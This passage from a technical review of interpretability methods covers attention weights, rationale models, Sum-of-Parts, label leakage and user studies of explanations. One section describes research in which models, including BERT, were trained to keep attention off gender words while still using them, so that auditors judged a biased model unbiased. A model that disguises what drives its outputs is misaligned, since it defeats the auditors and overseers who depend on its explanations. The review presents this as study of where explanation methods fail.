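| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most on three of the four tasks. On those three, the adversarial weights did much worse than the original ones, and on the two film review tasks they did worse even than equal weights. Trained attention weights therefore contain information about the data, namely which words matter for the task. However, the recurrent model could assign sensible weights and still base its prediction on something else, just as an activation pattern can locate a brain signal without describing how a linear model computes its output.

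### Erasing items in order of weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not the original words. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

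When Serrano and Smith erased the item with the highest attention weight, the output usually changed more than when they erased a random item, but in the vast majority of cases the predicted class stayed the same. They then erased items from the highest weight downwards until the class changed. In models with recurrent encoders and attention over individual words, they often had to erase a large share of the several hundred words in a text, which is too many for a useful explanation.

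Erasing items in order of gradient, meaning the sensitivity of the prediction to each attention weight, often changed the predicted class sooner than erasing them in order of attention weight. For every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. This can happen when, as in the two-item example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, erasing the first item leaves the class unchanged but erasing the second reverses it.

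The product of gradient and weight often did slightly better still. Because the classifier in these models is linear, this product is essentially each item's contribution to the winning class compared with the other classes. The experiment therefore supports displaying contributions instead of weights, although the contributions come from encoded vectors, not words.

### Models that hide the words they use

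In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain which words the model had used. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built tasks where they knew this. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers strengthened this pattern by removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons. A BiLSTM was 96.4% accurate with the gender words and about 93% accurate without them.

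They then trained models to keep attention weight away from the gender words. The share of the weight on those words fell from 50% to less than 0.1%, and accuracy remained at 96.4%. Models without access to the gender words did worse, so the new model must still have been using them. The results for BERT were similar.

Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each model with the attention weights highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated model's explanations almost as trustworthy as the original model's, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4. An auditor who relied on this highlighting would have passed a biased model. The sample was tiny, though the three students agreed almost perfectly.

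Attention weights could also be manipulated in machine translation, where their alignments look most convincing. From English to German, Pruthi and colleagues reduced the share of the weight on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. With equal weights, the score was 18.5. In some toy tasks, the manipulated weights had moved to positions one or two away from the correct word, where the encoder had presumably stored a copy of the information.

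### What the vector at a word's position contains

Pruthi and colleagues checked this explanation with a task that required only spotting gendered pronouns. After training, they set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the information to the vectors of neighbouring words. A model with attention directly over word vectors can't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had compensated for the low weights on the pronouns by making their vectors longer. A weight of 0.01 with a class score of 500 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 with a class score of 10, so a chart of contributions would have shown that this model relied on the pronouns, but not that the BiLSTM did.

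Models also mix information from different words when they are trained normally, with no attempt to hide anything. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure how much each token influences the vectors inside BERT. After the first layer, a token typically accounted for 31% of the influence on the vector at its own position, and after the last layer for only 11%. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest influence at 30% of the positions.

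Even so, a simple linear map was enough to identify the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. A vector can remain identifiable even when most of its content comes from other tokens. If anything, this makes heat maps more misleading, because a high weight on a vector that is still identifiable as "bank" may reflect the rest of the sentence.

### Weights that the output does not determine

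Brunner and colleagues also proved that the output of an attention head often doesn't determine its weights. Take three items whose vectors consist of a single number each, 0, 1 and 2. Two very different sets of weights give the same output:

$$0.4 \cdot 0 + 0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 1, \qquad 0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 1$$

The middle item has the lowest weight in the first case and by far the highest in the second. The later layers receive the same number in both cases, so the prediction is the same. The contributions of the three items also differ. They are 0, 0.2 and 0.8 in the first case and 0, 0.8 and 0.2 in the second.

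In general, if there are $n$ items and the head's vectors have $d$ dimensions, other valid weights give the same output whenever $n - d > 1$, except in extreme cases where nearly all the weight is on one item. Keeping the output the same places $d$ conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to one adds another, so the weights can vary when there are more than $d + 1$ items. The heads in BERT have 64 dimensions, so the result applies to texts of 66 tokens or more.

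As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights become (0, 0.2, 0.4). In the middle layers of BERT, raw attention peaks on the marker that separates sentences, and this peak disappears in effective attention. However, effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, which makes them harder to interpret.

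In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues found a gap in the proof. A transformer computes its attention scores by multiplying two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and short keys can produce only a limited range of score patterns. The model may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had similarly objected to weights that no model computed. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than people had thought, but still not reliably unique. They propose transformers with shorter keys or with larger vectors for each head, and report no loss of performance on ten text classification data sets.

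Making the weights unique solves only the mathematical problem, because they would still apply to vectors that mix information from several inputs. Even weights that aren't unique can be read directly from the running model. The theorem shows that the output doesn't depend on the exact weights, which is a good reason not to treat small differences in a heat map as meaningful.

### Sparse attention

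A model's heat maps would at least be shorter if it gave weight to only a few words. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, allows this because it can produce weights of exactly zero. For the earlier scores of 2.2 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1 and 0, while softmax gives 0.9 and 0.1.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention makes models easier to interpret, using BiLSTMs and transformers on three classification tasks. They measured how evenly the input words influenced each encoded vector, from 0 if a single word had all the influence to 1 if all words had equal influence. For a BiLSTM on film reviews, the score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. The largest reduction in their six comparisons was from 0.73 to 0.63. Even when sparse attention selected only a few vectors, those vectors therefore still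 depended on many words.

On film reviews, attention weights agreed less with the importance of the input words as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention leads the encoder to mix information from different words more. They call their analysis preliminary and note that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparse attention helpful using a different measure.

More recent work uses sparsity for a different purpose, to help researchers trace the computation inside a transformer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training an existing model with a penalty on its attention connections, while keeping its original training loss unchanged. The computation for a given task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the method back to SPARTAN, a 2025 model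 that predicts how objects in a scene behave, and says the method's main limitation is that it requires fine-tuning an already trained language model.

If the connections are sparse in every layer, each vector mixes fewer tokens, which partly answers Meister and colleagues' objection. But the feed-forward layers between the attention layers are still nonlinear, and the 2025 paper warns against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations.

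### Attribution methods as an alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what people want from an explanation. Attention weights may be good enough as a plausible account, even if other accounts exist. If people want the one faithful account, Wiegreffe and Pinter's own adversarial models are a reason for caution. Jain and Wallace had faithfulness in mind, so the two papers disagree less than their opposite titles suggest. But plausibility is a dangerous standard, because the manipulated heat maps of Pruthi and colleagues were plausible too.

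In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. The person seeking an explanation is typically a model developer, who usually wants to know which inputs mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods address this question directly by using gradients or similar calculations to assign importance to the inputs. They can take the whole network into account, including the encoder, while an attention weight describes only one step.

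Lopardo and colleagues compare the two approaches mathematically in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024). The difference is already visible in the simplest model, with one attention layer and a linear classifier. If $f$ is the logit, $z$ the weighted sum of the vectors and $s_i$ the attention score of item $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} = a_i\,w + a_i\,\big(w^\top h_i - w^\top z\big)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial h_i}$$

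The first term is the effect of changing the item's vector with the weights fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights. In the two-item example, raising the first item's score increases the logit at a rate of 0.46, and raising the second item's score lowers it at the same rate, even though one weight is nine times the other. A heat map of the weights does not show this effect or its sign.

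Attribution methods answer a better question than attention weights do, but as post-hoc methods they often disagree with one another.

### When the objections lapse

Most of the objections disappear if the encoder processes each item separately, only linear steps follow the attention layer, and the explanation displays contributions instead of weights. Separate encoding means that a weight on a position is a weight on the word there, and contributions reveal the influence of a word with a small weight but a long vector. RETAIN meets these conditions for hospital visits, as do Backpacks for word senses. Other weights could still produce the same logit, but this matters less when each term belongs to a known input. Similarly, 10 + 15 and 12 + 13 have the same sum, but a reader can still see which pair the model added. However, the explanation still doesn't show how other items influenced the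 weights.

The experiments support this. In models without an encoder, Serrano and Smith needed far fewer erasures to change the predicted class, and attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. These models were less accurate, however. The table shows their models with attention over individual words. The convolutional encoder combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side.

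| Accuracy | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo question topics | 75.5% | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| IMDB film ratings | 49.1% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| Amazon product ratings | 56.6% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| Yelp business ratings | 62.3% | 60.7% | 58.2% |

The convolutional encoder recovers much of the lost accuracy on the three rating tasks, and each of its vectors depends on at most five words. A contribution would therefore belong to a short phrase, much as BagNet's contributions belong to small image patches. Jain and Wallace instead recommend a model that first selects a few words and then predicts from those alone. Its encoder can mix the selected words freely without bringing in the others, but the selection can still pass on information about the label.

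## Sums over groups of features that the model selects

Jain and Wallace recommend select-then-predict models, which consist of two networks. The selector reads the whole input and picks some of its features, and the predictor makes the prediction from those features alone. In the general form, such a model is a sum with a single term, whose feature group changes from input to input.

### Rationales

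In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained such a model on beer reviews to predict the ratings for appearance, smell and palate. They call the selected words a rationale. For a beer rated five stars for appearance, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

The selector computes a probability of keeping each word, and the predictor estimates the rating $y$ from the words kept. Training minimises

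$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first penalty counts the selected words. The other counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases. Five consecutive words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while five scattered words cause ten.

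The training data doesn't label which words the model should select. Each word is also either selected or not, so a tiny change in the selector's weights usually leaves the selection unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few selections for each review and train the selector to make those with low losses more probable.

They checked the rationales on 994 reviews in which each sentence was labeled with the aspect it covers. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model and 38.3% for a linear classifier. For palate, the figures were 80.2%, 65.3% and 24.9%. This test measures plausibility. Ratings for different aspects of a beer are strongly correlated, so a comment on the taste can help predict the appearance rating. A rationale that includes such a comment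 would score lower on the test even if the predictor used the comment.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid the difficult joint training. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts, and compute an importance score for every word from its attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the words with the highest scores or the passage with the highest total.
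3. Train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

Attention weights are acceptable here, despite the objections to them, because they are used only to select the words that the new classifier receives. A poor selection lowers accuracy, but the classifier still receives no other input.

| F1 score (share of the text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
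| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The task in MultiRC is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. The table shows the best variant of each method, which slightly favours FRESH because it had four variants and the joint method had only two. The joint method's main weakness was instability. On the review sentences, its F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five runs with different random seeds, and the best run beat FRESH.

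These explanations can be long. The film reviews average 728 words, so 30% is about 220 words, and FRESH doesn't show how much each word contributed. Even when people read only a random passage of that length, they guessed the review's label correctly 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the passages that FRESH selected. On MultiRC, they were correct 65% of the time with random passages, 69% with FRESH's passages and 87% with passages chosen by people.

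Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH can't readily explain why it selected a particular rationale. The selector reads the whole text, so any word can affect which words it passes to the predictor.

### Sum-of-Parts

A single group of features is a poor fit for evidence spread over several places. Sum-of-Parts, by You and colleagues, selects up to 20 groups and adds the predictions from them. It starts from a trained network, the backbone, whose weights stay fixed.

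An attention layer first generates the groups. Each of its weight distributions covers all the features (patches for images, tokens for text), and the 20% with the highest weights form one group. For a photograph with 14 × 14 patches, a group has 39 patches, which needn't be adjacent. The masks that select each group's features are binary because a patch multiplied by a small weight would still carry information.

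The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each masked input, with everything outside the group set to zero. Finally, another attention layer compares the backbone's internal vectors for all the groups and computes one weight per group. It uses sparsemax, so many weights are exactly zero. The logit is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

where $g_i$ is the mask, $h$ the backbone and $c_i$ the weight. Suppose three groups give "beagle" logits of 6, 2 and −1, and their weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The contributions are then 4.2, 0.6 and 0, and the logit is 4.8.

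Training uses only the labels of whole inputs. It adjusts the two attention layers and a copy of part of the backbone that turns the features into vectors for the first attention layer. The cut-off at 20% is all-or-nothing, so it blocks the gradient. During training, You and colleagues therefore multiply each group's logit by the attention on its selected features minus the attention on the rest. If a group helps, training can improve the score by concentrating attention on it.

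The groups can overlap, so one patch may contribute to several terms of the sum. Unlike BagNet's patches, a group can also combine distant parts of an image, which lets the model use interactions between them.

### Insertion error

You and colleagues justify the use of groups with a theorem about insertion error. Start from an input of zeros, insert a subset $S$ of the real feature values, and compare the change in the true function $f^*$ with the contributions $\alpha_i$ of the groups that are now complete:

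$$\text{error}(S) = \Big| f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

The total insertion error is the sum over all subsets.

For $f^* = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, inserting either feature alone leaves the product at 0, and inserting both raises it to 1. If each feature has its own contribution, $\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_2$, the errors are $|\alpha_1|$, $|\alpha_2|$ and $|1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2|$. The three numbers inside the bars add up to 1, so the errors add up to at least 1 for any choice of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. A single group $\{1,2\}$ with a contribution of 1 has no error, because the group counts only when both features are present.

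The function $(x_1+x_2)^2$ at $(2,3)$ needs three groups for a total insertion error of zero. It expands to $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_2$, so the first feature contributes 4, the second 9 and the pair 12. With only one group, containing both features and contributing 25, the error would be 13 because neither feature alone would be assigned a contribution. You et al. prove that every polynomial has a set of groups with zero error, and that it needs no more groups than there are distinct sets of features in its terms.

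Insertion error differs from prediction error. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly predict 1, while contributions of 0 and 0 predict 0, but both pairs have an insertion error of exactly 1. A model with one feature per group can compute $x_1x_2$ perfectly everywhere if its coefficient for $x_1$ is $x_2$. The claim by You and colleagues that models with one feature per group can't model even simple polynomials is therefore too strong. It holds for additive models, whose coefficients are constant, but the theorem only limits how well the terms can match the effect of adding features.

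They also report that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. However, the number of subsets also grows exponentially. One of their examples is the sum of two overlapping products, each containing two thirds of the features. With 18 features, all equal to 1, setting every contribution to zero gives a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets, an average of less than 0.0005. The growth of the total therefore doesn't show that explanations by single features get worse in a typical test.

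The positive result guarantees that suitable groups exist, but not that training finds them or that 20 groups of equal size are enough for a photograph.

### What Sum-of-Parts achieved

The 2025 version of Sum-of-Parts, by You and colleagues, includes tests on three tasks. One uses ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Another uses CosmoGrid, a set of simulated maps of the matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two cosmological parameters.

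For comparison, they turned post-hoc methods into select-then-predict models by keeping the 20% of features with the highest importance and running the backbone on those alone. SHAP and RISE in the table are two of these models.

| Model | ImageNet-S (error) | MultiRC (error) | CosmoGrid (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with the full input | 9.7% | 31.8% | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 36.6% | 0.025 |
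| SHAP | 30.6% | 45.5% | 0.028 |
| RISE | 73.2% | 36.6% | 0.036 |
| FRESH | 53.7% | 38.6% | – |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-explainable models on the two image tasks and tied with RISE on MultiRC. But it made almost three times as many mistakes as its own backbone on ImageNet-S, and its squared error on CosmoGrid was also almost three times the backbone's.

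The comparison with the other models is less reliable. A B-cos network was wrong on 95.4% of the images, while Böhle and colleagues' B-cos networks were wrong on only 25 to 30% of ImageNet photographs. You and colleagues used the B-cos contributions only to choose patches and then ran the network on the chosen 20%, so the result is almost no evidence of how B-cos networks perform in normal use. BagNet's error also looks high for a network with a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, though top-1 error is always higher than top-5 error.

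Their version of FRESH leaves out the last step, training a new classifier on the extracts. Jain and colleagues included this step in their experiments, and keeping 20% of the words on MultiRC lowered the F1 score by only one point. Sum-of-Parts lost almost five points of accuracy on the same task. The measures differ, but the full FRESH might well have outperformed Sum-of-Parts.

The converted post-hoc methods also had only one group each, while the 20 groups of Sum-of-Parts can together cover the whole image. The error of Sum-of-Parts was about the same with 5 groups as with 20, but with 2 groups it rose by 6 points to about 33%, worse than SHAP with a single group. Much of the advantage on ImageNet-S therefore seems to come from the number of groups rather than a better choice of patches. With 20 groups, the backbone processes every input 20 times, while BagNet and FRESH need one pass.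 Using five groups would cut the computation to about a quarter. SHAP and RISE were also limited to 20 passes, which is very few for methods that rely on sampling.

The groups matched the outlined objects better than those of any other method, with an overlap of 0.63 on the measure used for the flood maps, compared with 0.51 for the next best method and 0.31 for BagNet. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups when the prediction was right and 57.3% when it was wrong, which suggests that some errors come from relying on the background.

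On the maps of the universe, the groups often corresponded to voids, which are large regions with little matter, or to dense clusters. Voids had an average weight of 50.7% in the estimates of matter density and 41.5% in the estimates of how unevenly matter is distributed. Clusters had average weights of 34.0% and 28.5%, respectively. These weights do not measure how much the prediction would change without a group, because they sum to one and the prediction is a weighted average of the groups' separate estimates. For example, if a void and a cluster each lead to an estimate of 0.3 and each have a weight of 0.5, the void contributes half of the sum, but the prediction is 0.3 with or without it.

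You et al. similarly note that in the deletion test, a model that relies on a single flower in a photograph loses its whole score when that flower is deleted, while a model that averages over several flowers loses little. The second model's explanation may be just as faithful. Sum-of-Parts had the best deletion score on ImageNet-S but the worst on MultiRC, and You et al. attribute poor results like the latter to groups that compensate for one another.

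### How a selection can give away the answer

Suppose a selector has to show the predictor one patch of a photograph of a dog or a cat. It identifies the animal from the whole photograph, then picks a patch on the left for a dog or on the right for a cat. Both patches show only grass, but the predictor soon learns to tell the animals apart by the patch's position and is always right.

The explanation is right that the predictor used only that patch. But the selector conveyed the label through its choice of patch, not through the grass in it. This is called leakage, and it can also happen with text if the selector keeps a comma in positive reviews and a full stop in negative ones. With 196 patches, the choice of one patch can signal 196 different classes, and the choice of two can signal 19,110.

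*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that joint training encourages such codes. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one. A sparsity penalty, meant to make the explanation more readable, therefore rewards leakage. If the label is uncertain, the selection can also encode probabilities.

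Such leakage also happens in practice. L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random selections that keep each feature with a probability of one half. Random selections contain no information about the label, so EVAL-X has to use the pixel values. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, it was right only 11.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

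Their own method, REAL-X, uses the same idea to prevent leakage. It trains the predictor on random selections and the selector to work with that predictor. BASE-X, a control, is optimised in the same way but trains the predictor and selector jointly. INVASE, another earlier method, also trains them jointly.

| Accuracy on handwritten digits | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
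| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A model that saw all the pixels reached 97.8%. The methods' own predictors were almost as accurate, so their accuracy alone would not have revealed the leakage. On chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when evaluated with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether their selections on 50 X-rays were sufficient for a diagnosis, and REAL-X almost always came first.

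A subtler form of leakage can occur even if every selected feature is useful. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain and a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. If the value is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the risk of death; otherwise, a chest X-ray might. The selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, and pass on only that image. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so the explanation can omit the blood test even though it matters for every patient. In simulations with a feature of this kind, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it in only 24 to 62% of cases.

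The rationale model of Lei and colleagues trains both networks together, so training can reward the same kind of leak. Training doesn't reward it in FRESH, because the importance scores come from a classifier that isn't trained to help the second one. But the scores do come from a network that has already classified the text. If the selection happens to reveal the label, the second classifier can learn to use it, because it trains on the selected extracts. Jethani and colleagues object to the retraining version of the feature-removal test for the same reason.

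According to the general definition in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024), a selection leaks if knowing which features it contains helps to predict the label even after one has seen their values. In the example with the grass, the patches look the same, but their position reveals the animal. The paper also proves that existing scores, including EVAL-X, don't always rank explanations without leakage above those with it. The troponin example suggests why. The heart scan is informative, so EVAL-X may give it a good score even though its selection also leaks the blood test's result. An explanation without leakage that shows a less informative feature would get a lower score.

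### Testing the masks of Sum-of-Parts

You et al. tested for leakage by training other networks to guess the class of an ImageNet photograph from the masks alone. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. FullGrad is one of the converted post-hoc methods.

| Accuracy from the masks alone | Sum-of-Parts | FRESH | FullGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.10% | 2.55% | 13.40% |
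| Linear model | 2.62% | 3.61% | 2.95% |
| Vision transformer | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

They conclude from the convolutional network's results that the masks of Sum-of-Parts don't leak. The linear model's accuracy casts doubt on this, because it is 26 times that of random guessing. A convolutional network that extracts no information from masks when a linear model extracts some has probably not learned the task well. The vision transformer extracted almost no information from the masks of any method, even those from which the convolutional network predicted the class correctly 13.40% of the time. Low accuracy in this test is therefore weak evidence that the masks contain no information.

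High accuracy isn't proof of a harmful code either. A mask that follows the outline of a giraffe reveals the class, but so do the pixels inside it. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, this would not count as leakage if the pixels already contain all the information that the outline gives the reader.

The frozen backbone is a better safeguard than the test. It was trained to classify complete photographs and doesn't change while the masks are trained, so it can't learn then that a patch on the left means "dog". Some risk remains because the backbone may behave oddly on images that are 80% black, and training could find masks that exploit this. You et al. consider the risk small for vision transformers, which usually handle missing patches well.

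Information can leak through the weights as well as the masks, because the layer that computes the weights takes the backbone's internal vectors for every group as input. Suppose group A gives "dog" a logit of 5 and "cat" a logit of 1, and group B gives the reverse. The model predicts a dog if A gets all the weight and a cat if B does. That choice might depend on a third group, which shows a dog lead but has a weight of zero itself. The explanation would then show only group A, and a network that examines the masks could not detect the leak, since the masks would be the same in both cases.

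The damage is limited because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the logit for a class can't exceed the highest logit that any group gives it. But with 20 groups to choose from, the weights can still change the logit a lot. A direct check would be to keep the masks and give all the groups equal weights. If accuracy fell sharply, much of the classification would depend on the choice of weights. One could also keep the masks fixed, change the pixels that appear only in groups with zero weight, and see whether the prediction changes.

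## Experiments on what people gain from transparent models

An explanation can report a model's computation exactly and still be of little use to the reader. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict the model's output, make better decisions with the model's help, or find its faults. These benefits don't always occur together, since someone who can predict every output may still not notice that one is wrong. There is good evidence only that explanations help people predict outputs, and only for sums of very few terms. In most experiments, people made better decisions because they saw the model's prediction, and the explanation added little. Whether people find faults seems to depend heavily on how well they know the data.

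### Predicting the model's output

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same predicted prices for the typical ones, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

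In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two weights guessed the model's output best. Their task was easy because the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. People who saw eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the national average gave the same result. The comparison that revealed the problem with eight weights was unplanned, but the difference was large in both experiments.

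Eight terms is a small number for an additive model, and an evidence map can have hundreds. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run supposedly interpretable models by hand and to work out how a small change in the input would affect the prediction. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

People read an additive model's curves instead of multiplying, so the shape of the curves matters too. Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading shape functions, using 144 plots. The number of peaks and valleys predicted the ratings well enough to serve as a simple measure of effort. By this measure, the jagged curves of boosted trees are harder to read than smooth splines, though perceived effort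 doesn't measure how many mistakes people make.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test for images. It consists of 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and BagNet's evidence maps for four unnamed species, and had to pick the species BagNet had predicted. BagNet chooses the class with the highest total, so they only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded 50.4% of the time when BagNet's prediction was correct and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method, the figures were 69.2% and 53.6%.

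People evidently can't add up hundreds of shades of colour by eye. Printing the total under each map would have made the task trivial, so the poor result has more to do with the display than with BagNet. Subtracting one class's map from another's might also help.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

On typical apartments, people who had a model estimated prices better than people who had none. But people whose model had two visible weights followed it no more closely than people whose model had eight hidden weights, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it. On average, participants in all the groups would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

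In a third experiment with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the revised estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure didn't differ significantly between the two groups either. It also didn't matter whether the advice supposedly came from a model or a human expert.

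Transparency did have an effect when the advice was bad. The researchers made up a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model predicted far too high a price for it because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model made the best estimates, and people who saw the weights did worse than those with a hidden model.

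Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, it disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants learned from the message exactly what to look for. Both remedies are easy to implement, and a system could use them with any model.

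The HIVE participants also trusted wrong predictions too often. They judged 75.6% of BagNet's correct bird predictions to be right, but also 57.6% of its wrong ones. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 72.4% and 67.2%. There was no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from the maps. When the model's prediction was correct, participants choosing the true species from four maps were right 45.6% of the time with BagNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When it was wrong, they did little better than chance with either. On this evidence, a built-in map is no more useful to laypeople than a post-hoc one, even though it describes the model's computation more faithfully.

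Participants' confidence in the predictions had almost no relation to how well Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines of objects. Good localisation scores therefore can't replace a test with people.

Participants valued the explanations even though they had often failed to help. Asked a hypothetical question, participants said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

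### Clinicians with built-in explanations

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that an evidence map can help experts. Six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, looked for early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They judged 60 images without help, 60 with a sparse BagNet's prediction and confidence, and 60 with the prediction, the confidence and up to twelve boxes around the patches with the most evidence. The images were split equally between healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The researchers chose them so that the model was right on exactly 75%.

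| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added 2.8 points, or ten of the 360 decisions. They seemed to help most with mild disease, where only the prediction and boxes together significantly improved on doctors working alone. But the 11.6-point difference between the prediction with boxes and the prediction alone could be due to chance ($p = 0.13$). For moderate disease, AI support had no significant effect on accuracy, and the doctors' confidence didn't change significantly either.

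The boxes did save time, about a quarter per image. This makes sense for a disease with tiny lesions, because a box shows the doctor where to look first. If the doctors did the three tasks in the order of the table, practice may account for part of the gain, though they were no faster on the second task than on the first. The doctors saw where the largest contributions were but not their values, so the study tested the map as a guide to where to look, not as a set of contributions that add up to the model's output. It also didn't test boxes from a post-hoc method, which contained lesions less often but might still have saved some time.

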